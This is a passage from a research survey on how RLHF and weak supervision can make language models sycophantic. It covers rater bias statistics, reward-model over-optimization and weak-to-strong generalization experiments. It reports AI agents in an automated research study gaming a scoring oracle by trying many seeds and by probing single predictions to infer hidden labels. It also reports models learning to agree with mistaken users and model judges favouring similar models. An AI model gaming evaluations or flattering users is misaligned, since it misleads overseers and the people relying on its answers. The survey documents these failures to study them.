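These figures would be the same if raters had chosen the agreeing reply only 51% of the time, provided the reward model had learned this slight preference exactly. Such a slight preference has much less effect in training with the KL penalty. At β = 5, it would raise agreement only from 30% to 34%.

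### How raters' choices become a gap in scores

Call a comparison between an agreeing reply and a correcting one a mixed pair. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing reply. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic, for a reward model of the Bradley–Terry type, as

B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs,

with the replies drawn from the original model. In the 60% example, B is 0.405.

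Agreeing replies score higher on average exactly when B is positive, provided that the Bradley–Terry model can describe the raters' choices (Theorem 4). The reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal the raters' actual ones. Each difference in score must then equal ln(P/(1 − P)) for that pair, so the average gap in scores equals B. Together with Theorem 2, this implies that a little optimization makes the model more sycophantic if B is positive.

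B averages log-odds rather than votes, so near-unanimous preferences count far more than mild ones. A 60% preference for agreement enters the average as 0.4, while a 99% preference for the correction enters as −4.6, enough to cancel 11 of the mild preferences. B can therefore be negative even when the majority favors agreement.

Suppose 80% of agreeing replies are tactful and beat any correcting reply 70% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of mixed comparisons. But B is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60, or about −0.24, so agreeing replies score lower on average and very light optimization reduces sycophancy.

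In this example, however, the reduction never exceeds 0.2 percentage points from a starting rate of 30%, and it disappears once β passes about 0.12. Stronger optimization removes the absurd replies, which had lowered the average, and keeps the tactful ones, so at β = 1 the model agrees 44% of the time. The sign of B therefore indicates the effect of the first small step of optimization, but it may be a poor guide to the effect of further optimization when scores vary widely.

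Reversing the raters' choices gives a more troubling case. Suppose 80% of the agreeing replies win only 30% of the time, but the other 20% are so persuasive that they win 99% of the time. Raters choose the correction in 56% of mixed comparisons, but B is +0.24. At β = 1, optimization raises the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 90%. Optimization can therefore make a model much more sycophantic even when raters choose the truthful reply most of the time.

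Theorem 4 assumes that raters' choices fit a single scale of scores. If they choose reply X over reply Y 60% of the time, and Y over Z 60% of the time, they must choose X over Z 69% of the time. Real raters may not, because they can judge one pair on accuracy and another on tone. Shapira and colleagues give a four-reply example in which such inconsistency makes B positive, at 0.32, while the fitted reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower on average.

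Theorem 5 limits how far this can go:

average gap in scores ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' probabilities on mixed pairs, and the actual and predicted probabilities for those pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ. With B at 0.405 and δ at 10%, the gap must be positive if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

### How strongly real preference data favour agreement

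Whether B is positive for real raters is an empirical question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, examined three public datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a website that compares models, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model rated how far each reply agreed with the user on a seven-point scale. In a separate check, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority's on 92% of 299 examples.

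| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | "More" minus "less" on false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, raters chose the reply that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the hypothetical 60%, but it includes many cases in which the user was right and agreement was the better reply. On false moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement, while those in Community Alignment slightly disfavored it. The 60% example may therefore describe some groups of raters and kinds of claim well, but not human feedback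 in general.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had assembled. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user's position, and 64 correcting replies by instructing it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

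The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, but favoured the correction on most. The share favouring agreement was similar across the sets of questions and the three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, accordingly interprets the paper as showing that RLHF can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on bias in the comparisons.

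The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the average gap and applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Some relation was expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the replies. But the gap was measured on replies that one model wrote on instruction, and it still predicted the direction of change for another model's ordinary replies. The prediction held even though best-of-N sampling selects the highest-scoring replies, which an average may not represent well.

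The researchers also compared two public versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The version with additional training by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, was more sycophantic than the version without it. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence, since they did not run the training themselves and could not vary the reward alone.

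The figure of 30 to 40% also needs some caution. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or longer replies, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style. Some prompts also have no factual answer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly an error.

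Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked the effect of optimization as they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, an algorithm that draws several replies to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A language model scored the replies according to a written rubric. Each rubric either emphasized a value, such as supportiveness or empathy, or favoured its opposite. The prompt for generating the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it anyway. The social harmony rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

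After 10 training steps, models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained to emphasize its opposite. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. By then the difference was positive for all 20 values.

The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The comparison is also between rubrics, not with the model before training. Still, the steady growth is what the theory predicts when optimization continues against a reward that favours agreement.

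### Reward models that are wrong in other ways

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any reply, and optimization that reaches the exact best solution. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Other research studies what happens when developers optimize an imperfectly trained reward model. Past a certain point, its scores keep rising while the quality they are supposed to measure falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

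Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI without human raters. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called its score the gold score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized language models against them. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

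gold score = d(a − b × d), where d = √KL,

and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value when d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

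The labels in this experiment always matched the gold standard, so the reward models' errors came from limited data and limited size. In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, the reward model learns perfectly and the errors come from the raters. A developer can reduce the errors that Gao and colleagues studied by collecting more comparisons, while more comparisons from raters who favour agreement only teach the reward model that preference more exactly. The experiment could not have revealed a bias in the gold reward model itself, because that bias would have counted as quality in the gold score.

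Random errors also behave differently from systematic ones. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise. If quality and noise vary equally, each point gained in score adds only half a point of quality, but quality never falls. Quality did fall in their experiments, so they conclude that the noise must have had a different form or that another kind of error was present.

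Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, true quality varies between replies with standard deviation s, and

gain in true quality ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL, and p is the chance that a given reply is a suitable answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimization. Data help slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only 37%.

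The researchers tested the relationship using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and learners with 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve closely fitted the best achievable gains, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest learner. The predicted curve still fitted when they added noise that made about a third of the labels wrong. This noise affected close comparisons most but favoured no particular kind of reply, so a learner could average it out with enough data, unlike the errors of raters who favour agreement.

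A KL limit chosen to prevent over-optimization may therefore do little to prevent sycophancy. Aouad and colleagues suggest a KL budget that scales with ln(pM), which is 12.6 when M is 300,000 comparisons and p is 1. In the 60% example, moving the model from 30% to 76% agreement on a prompt takes a KL of only 0.46.

Real optimization also departs from the ideal formula. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable gain, so the same KL can mean quite different amounts of optimization pressure. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

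Over-optimization does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as direct preference optimization. In these methods, a formula from Gao and colleagues related KL to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to the dataset's. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across RLHF, direct preference optimization and selection among finished replies.

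A reward model of limited size can also learn a bias towards agreement from sound judgements. Theorems 4 and 5 treat each prompt separately, so raters who reward agreement with true claims don't affect the scores for false ones. But a real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data contain many valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and the model may still learn a spurious general link between agreement and reward. It could then score agreement with false claims higher even if B were zero or negative on those claims.

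The 2024 study of direct alignment methods similarly found that models with less capacity, or with a tighter limit on KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as reply length. If agreement is also a simple feature, more capable models might rely on it less when they have good evidence about the truth, though the study did not test this.

A more capable student does not necessarily over-optimize more. When Gao and colleagues optimized models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between the learned score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. Both models are small by current standards, and the experiment measured overall quality, not agreement with users.

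## Experiments with small models as supervisors

Li and Cai prove that linear students inherit the errors they can represent and filter out the rest. Testing whether language models do the same requires a supervisor that makes mistakes, a student that knows more, and correct answers to check both against. Nobody has those answers when people supervise a capable model on hard questions, so in December 2023 Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and used tasks with known answers.

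### The design

For each task, Burns and colleagues did the following:

1. They split the training data in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct labels for the first half. This model became the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the second half, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling for calculating PGR.

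All the models shared GPT-4's general architecture and training data. The largest was GPT-4, which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They were base models, trained only to predict text, so none started with habits from RLHF.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers rewrote every question to have a yes-or-no answer and roughly balanced the answers, so guessing would score about 50%. In the chess task, the model was given the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to name the best next move. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

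For the language and reward-modelling tasks, the weak labels were probabilities. If the supervisor assigned "yes" a probability of 70%, the student trained on that 70%, and so learned something about the supervisor's uncertainty. In chess, the label was the move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability.

### How much of the gap the students closed

In nearly every combination of supervisor, student and task, the student beat its supervisor, but the size of the gain varied a great deal.

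| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the student was only somewhat larger | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Stays low |
| Passes over the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |

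The language results are the most encouraging, but they are medians across the 22 tasks, and the largest student recovered only about a quarter of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor.

In chess, larger students had a higher ceiling, but their accuracy after training on weak labels levelled off, so their PGR fell. Some large students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than they had before any fine-tuning. They lost some of the ability they had gained from the GPT-4 training data, which included games by fairly strong players. A student can therefore beat its supervisor and still end up worse than it started, which PGR does not show because it leaves out the student's starting performance.

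Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, and it had the weakest results. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly on models that are much more capable than the people rating them. They don't know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks, but one clue is that PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 when they first trained the models to predict the text of the replies, without preference labels. The student may not have already learned much about what distinguishes a good reply, which would leave less for the weak labels to elicit.

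The "correct" labels in this task are the human raters' own choices. If the raters liked replies that agreed with mistaken users, a student with a PGR of 1 would have learned that preference too, and a student that resisted it would have scored lower. The experiment measures how well a student recovers the human raters' judgement from a small model's labels, but it can't show whether students correct the raters' mistakes. It also stops at the reward model, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer optimized a chatbot against one of these students.

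### Signs of copying

If a student had unlimited data labelled by its supervisor and fitted it perfectly, it would reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for signs that their students were getting closer to copying their supervisors during training.

In the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of a single pass over the data. Ordinary overfitting happens when a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly. Here every example was new, so the student must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that also applied to questions it had not seen.

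To estimate how much the students lost by training too long, the researchers found the point in training when each student was most accurate. On reward modelling, stopping there would have raised PGR by about 0.05. On the language tasks, it would have added about 0.15 compared with the end of training, and about 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the supervisor on held-out questions. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. A developer could not use this stopping rule in practice because it requires the correct answers.

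The researchers also measured student-supervisor agreement, which was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, student and supervisor agree when both are right or both are wrong, and they can't both be right more often than the supervisor is. It follows that

share of questions both get wrong ≥ agreement − supervisor's accuracy.

If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Some of this overlap could arise without copying, because both models can get the same difficult questions wrong. The falling accuracy during training is better evidence that the students learned some of these mistakes from the labels.

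Copying also occurred without fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers put five examples with the supervisor's labels in the student's prompt. The student did worse than it did with five correctly labelled examples, but for the largest students this method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that on language questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students repeated the wrong answer less often than smaller ones did. Larger students might be expected to copy more mistakes, because they can fit more complicated patterns. In the chess and reward-modelling tasks, overall agreement with the supervisor also fell as students grew.

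A larger student can answer more questions correctly, which helps it resist wrong labels. It may also have trouble reproducing a small model's mistakes, because some may come from accidents of the small model's training that the larger model has no obvious way to predict from the question. Burns and colleagues note that earlier researchers had similar trouble when they trained one model to match another's predictions, even when the learner had ample capacity. Later theorists have proposed several other reasons why students don't simply copy their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, different regularization and early stopping, each of which gives the student an advantage over its supervisor.

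This finding is compatible with the drop in accuracy during training, which was greatest when the student was much larger than its supervisor. A large student can lose more accuracy from its best point and still finish with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small student, which never did much better than the supervisor.

Students can copy their supervisors less without correcting more errors. In chess, larger students agreed less with their supervisors but recovered a smaller share of the gap. A puzzle has many wrong moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's wrong move and choose another wrong one.

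A student that gives a wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. To test for this, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On a selection of language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the original base model was right 72% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a probe trained the same way was right 78% of the time, more often than the fine-tuned student itself. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels made it right 82% of the time. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though the student's answers still reflected some of its supervisor's mistakes. But the probes needed correct labels, which a developer with only a weak supervisor doesn't have.

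### Labels with equal accuracy and different mistakes

If students avoid a small model's mistakes because they are hard to predict, students should do worse when the mistakes are easy to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this by taking the correct labels for each language dataset and flipping as many as a real supervisor would have got wrong. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In others, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions on which the ceiling model was least sure, or the questions it had answered correctly with the most confidence.

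PGR varied widely between these versions. Students often improved for a while before starting to learn a real supervisor's mistakes. They learned the mistakes much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, and often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random.

A smaller experiment separated predictable from unpredictable mistakes more cleanly. The researchers ran questions from SciQ, a science dataset, through a medium-sized model and recorded its activations. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only some of the features in those activations. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. When trained on the supervisor's answers, the student did little better than the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers instead trained it on correct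 labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

They then combined the two kinds of mistake by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the features. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's before the flips. The student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as the theory predicts for a student that can represent its supervisor's mistakes.

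People's mistakes probably fit neither extreme. One likely pattern is that a supervisor labels easy questions well and hard ones badly. Burns and colleagues studied a favourable version of this by training models only on correct labels for easier chess puzzles, with difficulty rated by how well people do on them. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well. Removing the questions that a supervisor cannot judge may therefore keep its mistakes out of the training data, but the student won't necessarily do better on those questions.

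### An opinion in every prompt

In the experiment closest to sycophancy, Burns and colleagues used the real supervisor's labels and changed only the prompts. They added "I think this is {weak_label}. What do you think?" to each one, filling in "correct" or "incorrect" so that the stated opinion always matched the supervisor's label.

Average PGR fell to 0.002 (margin of error 0.003) from about 0.2 with the original prompts, which means the students had almost entirely stopped correcting their supervisors. If a supervisor scored 70% and the ceiling were 90%, the student's accuracy would drop from 74% to about 70%. Adding a loss that encouraged confident answers raised PGR to about 0.8 with the original prompts, but here PGR averaged only 0.046 with that loss.

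The labels were the same with and without the added sentence stating an opinion, so worse labels can't explain the result. The students' ignorance can't explain it either, because they corrected some of the same mistakes when the sentence was missing. The sentence gave them a simple way to match every label. This is the case of the rater who always sides with the user, and real language models behaved as the theory predicts.

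But the user's stated opinion always matched the label, whereas the human raters in the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined favoured agreement much less consistently. The experiment covers two extremes, this one and one with no stated opinion, so it doesn't show how often opinion and label must match before students start to side with mistaken users.

Relative to the labels, this is also copying rather than amplification, because a student that always repeats the opinion agrees with mistaken opinions exactly as often as the labels do. Burns and colleagues did not report how often the models went along with such opinions before training, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. They also did not report whether the students would have answered correctly if the sentence had been removed again after training. The "I" in the prompt expressed the supervisor's own judgement,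 so the user and the judge were the same. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the students learned to agree with whoever writes the prompt or to predict what their supervisor would say.

### How small models differ from human supervisors

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiments may overstate how well weak supervision will work when people supervise models more capable than themselves.

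The first concern, which the researchers call imitation saliency, is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's because they are common in a model's training text. If larger students copied fewer mistakes only because a small model's errors are hard to imitate, the trend could weaken or reverse with human supervisors. The researchers designed the experiment with an opinion in every prompt as an extreme test of this concern, since it made the supervisor trivially easy to imitate.

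The other difference is pretraining leakage. The students' training text probably contained much of what they needed to know, often with the right answers. For example, simple science questions like those in SciQ are common on the internet. The weak labels may only have needed to prompt the students to recall what people had already written. It could be harder to draw out knowledge that a future model works out for itself and that no person has written down.

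To check whether leakage explained their results, the researchers tested image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were linear classifiers on top of DINO models, which learn from images without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images. The smaller student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The larger one reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. As in chess, the larger student was more accurate but recovered less of its gap. Students can therefore beat their supervisors even when they have never seen a labelled example of the task before.

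For sycophancy on everyday facts, imitation saliency seems the more serious problem. A model has probably read many correct explanations of why astronauts float, but the misconception and polite agreement are also common in its training text, so both are easy to imitate.

### Repeating the experiments with newer models

The ChatGPT comparisons are proprietary, so later researchers have mostly repeated the design with open models and public data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students for 12 pairs of models on 15 language datasets, making 180 training runs in all. They wanted to know why students gain more from some supervisors than from others. Simple agreement is a poor guide, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. They therefore corrected for this:

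similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models of those accuracies would have if their mistakes were independent. For yes-or-no questions, a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student with 80% would be expected to agree 62% of the time. If they actually agree 81% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. When there are more than two options, it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

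Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less similar to their supervisors' mistakes. This supports Burns and colleagues' view that a supervisor's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy, although a correlation across tasks doesn't prove that the difference in mistakes caused the gain. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have improved. If supervisor and student share a misconception, the student has no better answer with which to correct the supervisor's label.

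Model supervisors also favor models similar to themselves, a systematic error that small size does not explain. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine gave higher marks to more similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

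The results on preference data are more mixed. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On new comparisons from the dataset used in training, students often matched or came close to the ceiling, whereas Burns and colleagues found a PGR of 0.1.

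However, PGR is hard to interpret here because the supervisor was sometimes already close to the ceiling. One student had a PGR of 15.4 after gaining only 1.23 points over a supervisor that was 0.08 points below the ceiling, and another had a PGR of −13.2. A high PGR is weak evidence of how the larger model handles wrong labels when correct labels would barely have helped it.

Le and colleagues also tested the students on datasets they had not trained on, which had different raters and different kinds of reply. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another. The student with the PGR of 15.4 had a slightly negative transfer score on a second harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels biases the student towards features specific to one dataset. If so, some of the apparent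 success comes from spurious cues that stop working when the raters or prompts change, and a test on comparisons from the same source would not reveal the problem.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) went beyond reward modelling and trained chatbots on weak preference labels. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences and then labelled the rest. The questions covered academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on its labels scored 55.8 on average, compared with 53.9 for models trained on human labels. But the scores came from another preference model, which would have given higher scores to answers that agreed with a mistaken user if it had learned to do so.

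Anthropic's first results on the problem were much like the original ones. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The tasks were to predict which chatbot reply people preferred and to check solutions to maths and coding problems. Most standard methods had a PGR of around 0.2. Two of the researchers then spent seven days tuning four methods on the chat data and reached 0.23 at best. The low PGR on preference data also held for this newer pair of models, at least where there was a substantial gap to recover.

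The researchers then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which could write code, train models and share their findings. After five days, the agents' best method reached 0.97. That figure may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. They tried many random seeds and kept the best, or changed one prediction at a time and used the resulting scores to work out the correct labels. Testing the methods on tasks they were not developed for is a better check. The best method also worked on the maths and coding data. A second worked on maths but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's initial answers, which were much worse for code.

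They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based partly on how strongly the student prefers one reply to the other. It then trains the student on the corrected labels. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the public chat data, but with Sonnet 4 the gain was half a point, which was within the margin of error. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* states in its headline that the results "vanished in production", but the test covered only one method.

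Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on real preference data to the base model's own preferences between the replies, which were too weak for the student to overrule many wrong labels. They suspect these preferences were weak because they had the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first.

The results of Wen and colleagues and of Le and colleagues support the finding that weak supervision is unreliable on preference data. Neither group tested whether larger students copy fewer mistakes, and their main measures do not distinguish errors learned from the supervisor from errors the student would have made anyway. The evidence on how student size affects copying is therefore still from the original experiments, in which the mistakes came from small models trained on correct labels.

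## Experiments on bias in the supervisor's own training data

In the experiments so far, supervisors made mistakes mainly because they were small. A supervisor can also pick up a bias from its training examples, even if every label was correct. For instance, if nearly all the users in its training data are right, it may learn to endorse whatever a user claims. The student then learns that habit from the supervisor's labels.

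### When the supervisor has seen few exceptions

Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can identify most photographs of them from the background alone. The background is a spurious cue, and the photographs that break the pattern, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how such minorities affect weak-to-strong training. They track two quantities:

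- ℓ, the minority share in the labelled data that trained the supervisor
- u, the minority share in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student

When supervisor and student are both linear models, the student provably beats its supervisor if the shares u and ℓ are equal and the student gets enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may do worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets.

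The formulas are simplest for a student that represents backgrounds in a completely different way from its supervisor. With unlimited labels from the supervisor, the errors are proportional to

supervisor: p + D(t − ℓ)²

student: 1 + D(u − ℓ)²

Here t is the minority share in the test data, and D measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor. The number p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses.

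Suppose p is 2, D is 20, the test data are balanced (t = 50%), and the minority made up 40% of the supervisor's training data. The supervisor's error is then 2 + 20 × 0.1² = 2.2. If the minority also makes up 40% of the student's data, the student's error is 1, less than half the supervisor's. If the minority makes up only 10%, the student's error is 1 + 20 × 0.3² = 2.8, which is higher than the supervisor's.

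The supervisor in this theory learns from a limited number of noisy labels, so it misjudges both the animal's features and the background's. These two errors tend to cancel out on data with the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data. The student can't reproduce the supervisor's background features, so it averages over them in its own data. If its data have the same mix as the supervisor's, the errors tend to cancel in that average. If the mix is different, part of the error remains, and the student only learns it more exactly from more of the same supervisor's labels.

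In the theory, students also gain less when they represent backgrounds similarly to their supervisors. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more when their mistakes differ from their supervisors'.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets, using ten supervisor-student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. They froze each model and trained only a classifier on top of it. The supervisor learned from balanced data in one set of runs and from the dataset's original, skewed mix in the other. In both sets, they then increased the minority share in the student's data and tested on balanced images.

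| Dataset | Spurious cue | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: pairs where the student's gain rose | Skewed supervisor: pairs where the student's gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water behind a bird | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Gender, when predicting age | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Indoor or outdoor scene behind a cat or dog | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
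| ImageNet-9 | Background behind one of nine kinds of object | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

More minority images raised the student's average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases when the supervisor was balanced, but lowered it in 32 of 40 when the supervisor was skewed. The supervisor stayed the same within each comparison. On the three datasets with defined groups, accuracy on the student's worst group followed the same pattern, rising in 29 of 30 cases with a balanced supervisor and falling in 22 of 30 with a skewed one.

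The result for skewed supervisors is surprising because adding rare cases is a standard way to stop a model from relying on a spurious cue. That approach depends on correct labels for the added cases, but here the labels came from a supervisor that was trained on few such cases and labeled them poorly. When the shares matched, students still beat their skewed supervisors on average on all four datasets.

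For sycophancy, the minority would be prompts in which the user is wrong. If a supervisor has rarely seen a mistaken user, giving the student many more such prompts could make it more sycophantic unless someone else labels them. However, the experiment did not test language models, and the theory covers only one way of acquiring a bias. In the theory, the supervisor would be right if it had unlimited labelled data, but a rater who believes in deferring to users would keep deferring even then.

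A more general mismatch between the two sets of data can have the same effect. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, and had it label corrupted ones. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. On other datasets, they trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random starting point. The supervisors' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which suggests that some of their errors came from chance in training, as in the theory of Liu and colleagues.

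### Robustness improves while unfairness stays the same

A student model may perform better if the unfamiliar data appears only after training. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a Pythia language model with 14 million parameters to supervise another with 410 million. In one task, the models learned to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The researchers then tested them on sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.

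The student was more accurate than its supervisor on the rewritten sentences, even when the researchers did nothing to make either model robust. When they trained the supervisor with random noise added to its representations of words, it scored 72% and the student 75%. The supervisor in this experiment labelled ordinary sentences, so its difficulty with unusual styles did not affect the labels. The student could rely on its better knowledge of language when the style changed. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the supervisor labelled the unfamiliar images themselves, so its mistakes on them became training targets.

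Fairness gave a different result. For this test, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the Adult dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness by the demographic parity difference, which is

share of one sex predicted to earn over $50,000 − share of the other sex predicted to earn over $50,000.

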